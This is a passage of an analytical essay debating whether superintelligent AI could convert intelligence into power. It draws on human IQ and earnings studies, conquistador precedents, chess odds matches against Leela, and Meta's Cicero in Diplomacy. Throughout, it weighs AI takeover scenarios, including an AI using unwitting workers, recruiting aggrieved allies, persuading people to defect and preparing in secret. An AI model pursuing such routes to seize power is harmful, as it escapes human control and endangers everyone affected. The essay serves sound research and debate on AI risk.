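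This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. An AI that is better than humans at planning and persuasion is more likely to succeed at each of these steps, but it would not necessarily succeed at every one. The strongest part of Richards's objection is that stolen money and passwords do not make chips unless people keep the factories running. But the workers would not have to support the AI or even know about it. They might be filling orders from what looked like an ordinary customer.

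The reply is more convincing about the checkpoint before a superintelligence exists. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new abilities have emerged in AI models without warning, and that developers still understand little about how their models work. Companies also lose money if they stop while their competitors continue. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, and no leading lab paused. Few people thought those systems were about to take over, so the labs' refusal is weak evidence of what they would do in an obvious emergency. But the danger may not be obvious when people reach the checkpoint.

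## Intelligence and power among humans, argued from 2016 to 2026

People on both sides of the dispute over superintelligence appeal to what intelligence has done for humans. Comparing humans with other animals seems to show that the most intelligent species gains control, but comparing people with each other suggests a weaker link between intelligence and power, because the most intelligent people seldom hold power.

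### Chimpanzees and mice

Many writers make Bostrom's gorilla argument using chimpanzees instead. An adult chimpanzee is stronger than a human, but humans decide whether to cut down its forest, apparently because humans are more intelligent.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, called this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human with no education or tools might also do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. And chimpanzees did not influence how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

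Carlsmith still favoured great caution. He used "intelligence" to mean abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and he thought that these, together with inherited culture and technology, had let humans transform their surroundings as no other species has. Human brains are also far from the limits of what is possible. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the brain must fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts.

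The mice are relevant for the same reason as Davis's elephant. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have no more control over other species, whereas humans have a great deal. This suggests a threshold somewhere between chimpanzees and us, but we can't infer from it whether there is another one above us.

### Knowledge that nobody worked out alone

Carlsmith cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on the helplessness of lone humans. Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success mainly to learning from one another. One of his cases is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, made flour from a fern called nardoo. Neither they nor the explorers knew that nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1, but the Yandruwandha had inherited a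 recipe that made it safe to eat. Burke and Wills ate nardoo without some of the necessary steps, and both died, probably in part from vitamin B1 deficiency. Their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha and survived.

Henrich also discusses an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who in 2007 gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

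In *Better without AI* (2023), the former AI researcher David Chapman used the timing of human success to challenge the chimpanzee argument. He wrote that for hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. If our species is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, humans lived without farming for about 96% of their history. Innate intelligence almost certainly did not rise when the industrial revolution began, so something else must explain why power grew so quickly then. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about knowledge and tools.

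François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, reached a similar conclusion in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools, institutions and other people. He also observed that most of the millions of people with very high IQs live ordinary lives. He thought someone with an IQ of 130 is much more likely to do well than someone with an IQ of 70, but he saw no evidence that an IQ of 170 brings more impact than an IQ of 130.

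The forum post *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* restates the argument from culture as a claim about a threshold. Humans may have become just intelligent enough for complex language, which let billions of people combine what they learned. The writer is more powerful than a chimpanzee because of guns and metal cages, which nobody invented from first principles. On this view, an AI would not gain the same advantage over us, because we already have language.

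The argument from culture shows that a growing stock of knowledge can multiply power many times over while brains stay the same. But a species needs a certain kind of mind to use that knowledge. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to obey some spoken commands but never to speak. An AI, however, doesn't have to build up its own culture. Someone who replied to the forum post noted that a copy of Wikipedia takes up about 20 gigabytes, and language models learn from far more text than that. Burke and Wills died because they didn't know one recipe, which an AI could probably have looked up.

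### Cats and emus

The best-known list of clever minds that fail to get their way comes from a 2016 talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking might understand the cat perfectly and still be unable to move it. Cegłowski added that Einstein could use his arms but would have had trouble too.

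Cegłowski also described Australia's 1932 war on emus, in which the government sent soldiers with machine guns to shoot birds that were damaging wheat farms. The emus scattered, and the soldiers gave up after killing about a thousand of some 20,000. He considered the emus the winners. But two years later, the authorities paid bounties on about 57,000 emus in six months. A more intelligent species can choose a bad method and then try another.

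The cat is a better example of what a mind lacks when it has no hands. But the real Hawking had assistants, and he could have asked one of them to wrap the cat in a towel. That would have worked because people carried out his requests. A boxed AI can also make requests, but people won't necessarily carry them out.

Cegłowski also argued that a brilliant mind may not want to achieve very much. His example was a roommate, the most intelligent person he had ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. He also thought that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make microchips again. They would still have their knowledge, but they would have no refined silicon, no machine tools and nobody to make either.

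### Patel on authority and trust

Patel made a more general version of this criticism in his essay on conflating intelligence with power, published on 16 May 2026. Asked what intelligence was, he had answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

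If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the narrower of the two senses in this debate, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel wrote that "the physicists are not running the world" and guessed that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. A departing president loses command of the armed forces at noon on inauguration day, even though their intelligence hasn't changed.

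Patel believes intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income, but that a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does. The proposed reason is that clever people benefit those around them, since societies with more of them save more, cooperate more and can organise projects such as building semiconductors. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented a high-pressure steam engine but gained little power, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave, while his country, which had many people like him, built an empire.

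The national comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Estimates of average IQ for many countries come from small or unrepresentative samples. Wealth also pays for the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores, so higher scores are partly a result of wealth. Trevithick's story, which doesn't depend on those estimates, shows that someone other than the inventor can gain power from an idea, because ideas spread and rulers can employ clever people.

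Patel allows that an AI could seek power, and he says a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that companies now make AI systems smarter by training them for valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks isn't strongly correlated with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and he doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world.

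But people also have to win authority, and some are much better at it than others. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922 and used his control over appointments to fill the party with his supporters. A reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person probably couldn't, so intelligence is still one requirement even if it doesn't decide who wins.

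### What a correlation of 0.3 means

In *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007), the economist Jay Zagorsky used data on 7,403 Americans to compare test scores with income and wealth. The correlation was about 0.3 for income and 0.16 for wealth, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. After accounting for other differences between people, he still found that higher scores went with higher income, but he found no clear relationship with wealth. Tarmo Strenze combined the results of many studies the same year and put the correlation with income nearer 0.2.

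To see what 0.3 means, measure both the test score, $X$, and income, $Y$, in standard deviations from the average. A standard deviation is a measure of how spread out people are, and on an IQ test it is usually 15 points. Then

$$Y = 0.3X + 0.954\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else, such as family, health, choice of career and luck, also measured in standard deviations. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The score contributes $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and everything else contributes $0.954^2 = 0.91$, so the score explains 9% of the variance in income. For wealth, the figure is $0.16^2$, or under 3%.

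A correlation this small has little effect on most comparisons between two people. If IQ and income (on a suitable scale) both follow bell curves, someone with an IQ of 115 will earn more than someone with an IQ of 100 about 59% of the time. The effect is larger at the extremes. Under the same assumptions, a person with an IQ of 130 has about a 1 in 28 chance of being in the top 1% of earners, compared with about 1 in 135 for a person of average IQ. So the rich can be noticeably cleverer than average even though most clever people aren't rich.

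### Chief executives and politicians

Sweden used to test nearly all its young men for military service, so researchers can compare men's ability at 18 with the positions they later reached. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, including about 26,000 who became chief executives. The army had given each man a four-part test of cognitive ability and measured his height. A psychologist had also interviewed him and rated his "noncognitive ability", which included persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

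The table compares the typical chief executive of a large company (more than about $1.3 billion in assets) with other men. The last column gives each trait's relative weight in predicting who became a chief executive of any company.

| Trait at 18 | Share of men below the median large-company chief executive | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
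| Height | 74% | 12% |
| All three combined | 95% | – |

Patel's guess about height is wrong for this group, since cognitive ability predicted who became a chief executive better than height did. One centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. But cognitive ability mattered less than the traits the psychologists rated, and fewer than a fifth of large-company chief executives were in the top 5% for it.

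The traits also leave most of the outcome unexplained. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men in lower-level management careers had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many of them simply didn't want the top job. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of this premium. Among chief executives, the traits together explained 9% of the variation in pay, while company size explained 39%. This supports Patel's view, because it suggests that pay depends far more on what a chief executive is in charge of than on these measures of ability.

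*Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues, used the same military tests to study all of Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament. The politicians scored higher than the people they represented, both on the cognitive test and on the psychologists' ratings of leadership, and the advantage was larger in higher offices. It remained when the researchers compared politicians with their own siblings, so a privileged upbringing cannot be the whole explanation. At least in Sweden, voters and parties seem to select for ability, but they don't choose the cleverest people available.

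### Whether the link fades at the top

If intelligence brings diminishing returns, the highest earners might be no cleverer than those just below them. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found this pattern among about 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers thought family resources or luck were more likely than ability to explain extreme success.

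Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, added that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges, members of parliament and similar groups were unrelated to their cognitive ability. The University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the research covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

The plateau may be peculiar to the Swedish data. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, the economist Marko Terviö (2023) looked for one in Finland, which also tested its conscripts. He had scores for 476,000 men and used mainly those born before 1975. Below the top tenth of earners, his graph looked almost the same as the Swedish one, but at the top the Finnish line became steeper. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average score around the 60th percentile of ability. At the 90th percentile of earnings the average was around the 68th, and in the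 top 1% it was around the 80th. A later study, whose abstract Cowen (2024) reposted in *IQ matters more at the very top*, found a similar curve in Finland and Norway, with more than 350,000 men from each country.

Terviö could not explain the difference, but he suggested that business owners in one country might report more of their income as capital gains, or that future high earners in Sweden might have taken the test less seriously. The evidence for a plateau is mixed even within Sweden, because Adams and colleagues, also using Swedish data, had found that chief executives' pay rose almost in a straight line with ability.

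A plateau would also not prove that extra ability stops raising earnings. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how clever top earners were. If luck produces most very high incomes, those earners need not be exceptionally clever, even when each extra point of ability brings more money. Terviö also examined how earnings varied with ability, and found that average earnings rose across the whole range of test scores, a little faster near the top. He cited research on Finnish patents in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. These findings weaken Chollet's claim that high ability stops mattering, although a military test with 40 questions in each part can't distinguish an IQ of 130 from one of 170.

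### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

More intelligence could even reduce a leader's influence if followers stop understanding what the leader says. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned this idea into a model in 1985. In his model, people follow a leader who is more intelligent than they are, but only if the gap is no more than one standard deviation. Anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. If $x$ is how far the leader is above the group's average, in standard deviations, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the group below that point, the leader's influence is

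$$\big[\Phi(x) - \Phi(x-1)\big] - \big[1 - \Phi(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the share who follow, and the second is the share who might criticise. The result is highest at $x = \tfrac12 + \ln 2$, or about 1.2 standard deviations above average. A leader there has 31% of the group as followers and 12% as critics. At three standard deviations there are almost no critics, but only 2% of the group can follow.

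Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the model on 379 middle managers, most of them in Europe. They asked 2,905 subordinates, colleagues and bosses to rate the managers' leadership, and had complete data, including intelligence scores, for 171 managers. They assumed the people being led had an average IQ of about 106, so the model predicted a peak at 124. Ratings of good leadership peaked at an IQ of about 120 and were falling by 128.

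The decline is based on very few people, since only about ten of the 171 managers would have scored 128 or more if the scores followed a bell curve. The ratings also measure how a manager appears to others, which may differ from what the manager achieves. Antonakis and colleagues mention research showing that more brilliant American presidents performed better in office but won election by narrower margins.

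The model assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say. If they could simplify it without seeming condescending, the decline would disappear. A superintelligence with better social skills than any human, as in Bostrom's definition, should be able to explain itself at any level, so the finding gives little reason to expect the same decline in its case.

### Why the human range is a poor guide

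A correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Suppose that in the formula for income, each point of intelligence has the same effect, but people's intelligence varies ten times as much. Intelligence then contributes $(0.3 \times 10)^2 = 9$ to the variance in income while everything else still contributes 0.91, so the share due to intelligence rises from 9% to 91%. The weak correlations among humans therefore don't show that a much larger difference in intelligence would have a weak effect.

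They don't show that it would have a strong one either. If we extend the line, a mind ten standard deviations above average would have an income three standard deviations above average. About one person in 740 earns that much, or some 11 million people worldwide, and few of them have any influence over events beyond their work. The real curve could rise much faster beyond the human range, or it could flatten or turn down. Nobody has measured it there, and IQ has no clear meaning so far above the scores of the people on whom psychologists base the scale.

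Human data also come from people who have roughly the same body and lifespan and a single working memory. A machine might differ from people in all of these as well as in intelligence, so if it gained power, it would be hard to say how much of that came from its greater intelligence.

### Small forces that conquered large states

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three cases of small groups taking control of far larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean, between 1510 and 1515, usually with no more than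 about 2,000 men.

Kokotajlo argued that modest advantages in technology and experience, combined with cunning, had been enough for these men to take over whole regions, though he did not claim that they were more intelligent than the people they conquered. He thought three such cases within a few decades were too many to dismiss as a fluke. An AI might therefore need a much smaller lead than in the usual takeover story.

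Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), give much more credit to disease and local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, and much of the population. When Cortés besieged the city the next year, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother.

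Disease is a serious objection for Mexico and Peru, but it doesn't explain the Portuguese victories, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. The conquerors' reliance on allies can also support the argument, because a small group can become powerful by finding people with a grievance and recruiting them. But the allies had their own aims, and the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés to defeat their enemy. Without that existing conflict, he would probably have had only a small force.

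Cortés and Pizarro also each tried to take over existing authority by capturing an emperor and giving orders through him. This worked for a time in Peru, where Atahualpa's subjects brought a huge ransom in gold and silver. In Mexico, Moctezuma lost his people's respect, and they drove the Spaniards out of the capital, killing many of them. Patel's view fits both outcomes, since an emperor was useful to his captors only while people obeyed him.

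Looking only at famous conquerors exaggerates how often such expeditions succeed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 400 men to conquer the region. He sent about 300 of them inland, and four survived. A fair estimate of the odds would need a list of all such expeditions, including the ones that disappeared.

The conquerors give some support to the takeover claim, but very little to the idea that intelligence alone brings power, because they had ships, steel and horses that other people had produced, and an empire that could send reinforcements.

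### Yudkowsky and Soares's answer

Yudkowsky has long replied that critics are thinking of the wrong kind of intelligence. He argues that charm, political judgement and a talent for business also come from the brain, and that no chimpanzee has ever run a company, but people hear "intelligence" and picture a poor professor with a very high IQ. On this account, the human data cover only minds that are nearly identical, and a sufficiently capable mind could learn to obtain the authority and trust that Patel describes.

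Yudkowsky and Soares develop the reply in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website of their 2025 book. They complain that films portray clever characters as people who have memorised scientific facts and are bad at romance, whereas an intelligent villain would choose plans that work. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. When they asked the language model GPT-4o whether Ultron had better options, it promptly listed several. They conclude that if an ordinary viewer can see the flaw in a plan, a dangerous AI would see it too.

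Their main example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If he makes a move that looks bad to you, you look at the board again to find out what you missed. They call a player "instrumentally efficient" relative to you if you can't predict any way the player is failing to reach a goal. Someone is "epistemically efficient" relative to you if you can't predict how their estimates will be wrong. Neither kind of efficiency requires perfection. Advanced aliens could not state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the sun, but you would be foolish to expect their estimate to be 10% too low because they had forgotten that hydrogen is light.

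They give the stock market as a broader real example. Suppose your uncle buys shares in Nintendo because he enjoys *Super Mario Bros.* The people selling to him have also heard of the game, and other traders have already moved the price to reflect what they know. The price may turn out to be wrong, but your uncle can't tell in which direction.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects to outwit a superintelligence with a trick that a human opponent would spot. It is less effective against Cegłowski and Patel, who say the right move may not exist or may require things the player doesn't have. Carlsen may find better moves than any you could suggest, but he will still lose from a hopeless position. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe intelligence partly as a tendency to succeed, which again links intelligence and power almost by definition.

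Adams and colleagues' data can partly test the broader definition, because they cover persistence, emotional stability and other social traits as well as reasoning. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability alone, but in the top 5% when these other traits and height were included. Yudkowsky is right that a test of reasoning misses much of what helps people rise. But all these measures together explained only 9% of the differences in chief executives' pay. The rest may include abilities the army did not measure, but it also includes connections, timing and luck.

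The stock market shows that good judgement can come with very little control. Hardly anyone can consistently beat its prices, yet it could not prevent the New York exchange from closing at the start of the First World War and staying shut for about four months. However, a market has no goals or plans, so it had no reason to resist. A superintelligence might have foreseen the closure and prepared for it.

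## Games that set skill against material, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can't separate the effect of ability on a person's career from the effects of money, allies and luck. Chess players can come close to separating skill from material by giving odds, an old custom in which the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or the queen and the usual rules otherwise apply. The results show how much material an advantage in skill can make up for.

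### Ratings and the value of a piece

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the score that A should average per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is $1/(1 + 0.1)$, or about 0.91. A gap of 800 points gives 0.99. After each game, a player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score and $K$ is a constant, usually 10 for top players. With $K = 10$, a favourite with an expected score of 0.91 gains 0.9 points for a win and drops 9.1 for a loss. Players must reach 2500 to become grandmasters and 2400 to become international masters, the next title down.

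The same scale can measure the value of a missing piece. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal quotes estimates by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman. When Kaufman was rated about 2400, he broke even if he started without a knight against players rated about 1800, so the knight was worth about 600 points. Extra resources help most when their owner knows how to use them. By Kaufman's estimates, a knight is worth about 1,000 points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because children at that level soon lose pieces by accident.

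### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, a casual player with an estimated rating of 1100, wanted to know what it would take to beat Stockfish 14, an engine rated about 3550. With equal material, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million. With an extra queen, titotal won at the first attempt and lost only one game in ten. Games in which Stockfish lacked both bishops came out about even. When it lacked a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before managing a draw and played some 30 more before winning one. Without a knight, Stockfish won every time.

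titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen 30, which is a lead of 30%. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 to 18 and the lead grows to 50%.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to discuss the details because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win, given an extra queen.

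A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* thought the experiment understated what skill could do. Stockfish evaluates its moves against perfect replies, so it doesn't set traps that would catch an amateur but not a perfect opponent.

### Leela's matches

The evidence for this came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose volunteers trained neural networks to play without a piece. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023 even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 while giving odds. The table shows later results. The times listed are the human's total for the game, plus the seconds added for each move. Leela usually took a second or two per move.

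| Date | Leela's handicap | Opponent | Human's time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | David Navara | Fast, varied | 3–7 |
| By November 2024 | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang | Fast, varied | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | Benjamin won |
| May 2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
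| Mid-2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| July 2025 | Queen | Jaan Ehlvest | 3 min | 3–1 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| By March 2026 | Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

All the named opponents are grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Leela played Navara with an ordinary network and Liang with a specialised one. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes the Lenderman games, an unofficial match. Nakamura, one of the two highest-rated players in the world in early 2025, lost heavily at knight odds (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). After that defeat, he expected the missing rook to make more difference than it did (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes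 trilogy with Leela*). Ehlvest, who was 63 and had once been fifth in the world, thought he lost mainly because he moved too quickly. Restrepo's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025) quotes Kaufman's account of that match.

Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers, so most of these reports come from someone involved in the project. Casual online games may also make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing once they win regularly, and that they copy Leela's speed and so play worse than usual.

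### Where the engine stops winning

Leela does much worse when its opponents have more time to think. Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, practised for his match with 10 minutes per game plus 3 seconds a move. Kaufman (2024) reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that Benjamin scored 94% in practice when Leela played without its queen and 28% when it played without a rook. When it played without a knight, he won one of 77 games and drew 14. He won the match, which was also played at knight odds but with an hour per game.

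The Jerusalem event is the best test of slow play, because the organisers offered prize money and guarded against cheating. Leela scored 22 points out of 31 against players with an average rating of 2166. The formula predicts that score for a player rated $400\log_{10}(22/9)$, or 155 points, above the opposition, so Leela played like someone rated 2321. In three-minute games at the same odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, it played like someone rated 2909. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) attributes most of that 588-point difference to how much time the humans had. It estimates that in slow chess against Leela, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight.

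Even so, nobody in Jerusalem won with an extra rook unless Stockfish rated their moves at least 97% accurate, and some players lost at 92%. Leela reduced the disadvantage a little at a time until one serious mistake made the game close.

In another long series, Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 of these games, with three minutes plus one second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong finished ahead, and that beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. An extra queen was therefore enough for Benjamin with ten minutes, and a queen for a knight was enough for Xiong with three, but not for most of the others who tried.

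### When searching further makes play worse

An engine searches by trying out sequences of moves, and ordinary search gives increasing weight to the best replies it finds for the opponent. When Leela is a queen down, every sequence therefore ends in defeat. Kaufman (2025), later in the discussion of the Benjamin match, explained that searching deeper "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless". The engine then picks the move that would delay defeat longest against another engine, which is seldom one that would trouble a human.

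Joshi's method, search-contempt, limits how well the imagined opponent plays. Once the search has visited a position where the opponent is to move a set number of times, it freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply. Later visits draw replies in those same proportions, mistakes included, while the search for Leela's own moves goes on improving. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent:

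| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, 200 times as much calculation raised the win rate by only two percentage points. With a better model of the opponent, the same increase more than doubled the win rate. Against people online, the change added about 150 Elo points. The benefit of extra calculation therefore depended on whether the engine predicted its opponent's mistakes. titotal's extra queen was enough to beat Stockfish partly because Stockfish chose moves suited to a much better opponent.

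Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes the resulting style. Leela avoids exchanges and steers towards unusual pawn structures that few people have studied. Some of these moves would be bad against an equally strong opponent.

Skill against one opponent may not carry over to another. In Go, researchers trained a program that reliably beats KataGo, which is stronger than top professionals, by exploiting one weakness. *Human games* reports that a novice on the research team then convincingly beat the researchers' program. KataGo would easily beat the novice, so the three form a circle that no set of Elo ratings can represent.

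### Ceilings

In some games, such as tic-tac-toe, extra skill soon stops helping. A perfect player averages 0.5 points per game against a competent one, which corresponds to an Elo gap of zero. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

Luck also limits the advantage of a better player. Suppose pure chance decides a share $q$ of games, which the players split evenly, and the better player wins all the rest. The better player's expected score is then

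$$(1 - q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

If chance decides half the games, no player can average more than 0.75 points per game, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points. But luck evens out over many rounds. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,001 rounds. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat professionals by only about five big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands, and it took 10,000 hands to show that this was probably not luck. An AI that had a single chance to seize power could not rely on luck evening out.

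Skill can only achieve so much in chess at rook odds too, since a perfect opponent would win every game. Leela's wins all depended on human mistakes, and its results show how far even grandmasters are from perfect play with three minutes on the clock.

### Games that need other people's help

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War and compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep a promise. Equal forces block each other, so a Diplomacy player, unlike a chess player, usually needs a neighbour's support to advance.

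In 2022 Meta built Cicero, an AI system that could play the full game of Diplomacy in English. Its planning component used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, and chose Cicero's moves. A language model wrote messages to suit those plans, and filters removed messages that made no sense or would have harmed Cicero's position. Meta entered it anonymously in 40 online league games against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the available points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it finished in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

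An equal share among seven players would be about 14%, so this was a strong result, but far from the near-certain victory of a chess engine with equal material. It is also unclear how much of the result came from negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports about two dozen further games between Cicero and people, who marked the messages they thought were deceptive. Cicero usually outplayed them through strategy, but it was weak at persuasion and deception.

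Later systems rely more on general language models. *Richelieu* (2024) introduces an agent that improves by playing against itself. The paper criticises Cicero's design because training the language model and the planner separately makes continual improvement difficult, and because the system depends heavily on data from human players. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play without special training. After each round of talks, the model has to record which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to keep those agreements. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label tactics such as reassurance, and examines which ones are associated with success. These papers mostly study models playing each other or records of past games, so Cicero's league is still the clearer test against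 people, and Cicero's language model was far weaker than those of 2026.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that you can be confident a chess champion will beat you without being able to predict a single move. If you could predict the moves, you would play as well as the champion. The Elo formula similarly forecasts results using only the players' ratings, not their moves. This is a good answer to critics who won't take the takeover claim seriously until someone explains how an AI would win.

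However, the forecast requires past results from the same game, played with the same resources. The formula gave titotal one chance in 1.3 million, but one extra piece made titotal the favourite. There is no record of conflicts between people and a superintelligence, so nobody can work out from past results how large an advantage people would need.

titotal's own result is also a warning against the opposite mistake. The LessWrong commenter pointed out that Leela, a queen down, easily beats players of titotal's strength. Anyone who had decided from the Stockfish games that a queen was a safe margin would have been wrong about a later engine, though in chess this costs only a lost game.

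### From the board to politics, war and business

Patel objected that games are designed to reward strategic reasoning. They also allow far more practice than real conflicts do. By December 2025, Leela's bots had played more than a million odds games, and their operators kept removing openings that gave poor results. A politician may run in a dozen elections in a lifetime, and a failed coup usually ends the plotter's career. An AI could rehearse in simulations, but these would be only as good as its predictions of how people would respond and how events would unfold.

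titotal thinks several features of the real world favour the more intelligent side, including secrets, new technology and the chance to persuade opponents to defect. A chess queen never changes sides, whereas soldiers and employees sometimes do. Poker shows that hidden information is no barrier to a good program. Secrecy can also conceal that there is a contest at all, as in the hidden preparation that Bostrom described.

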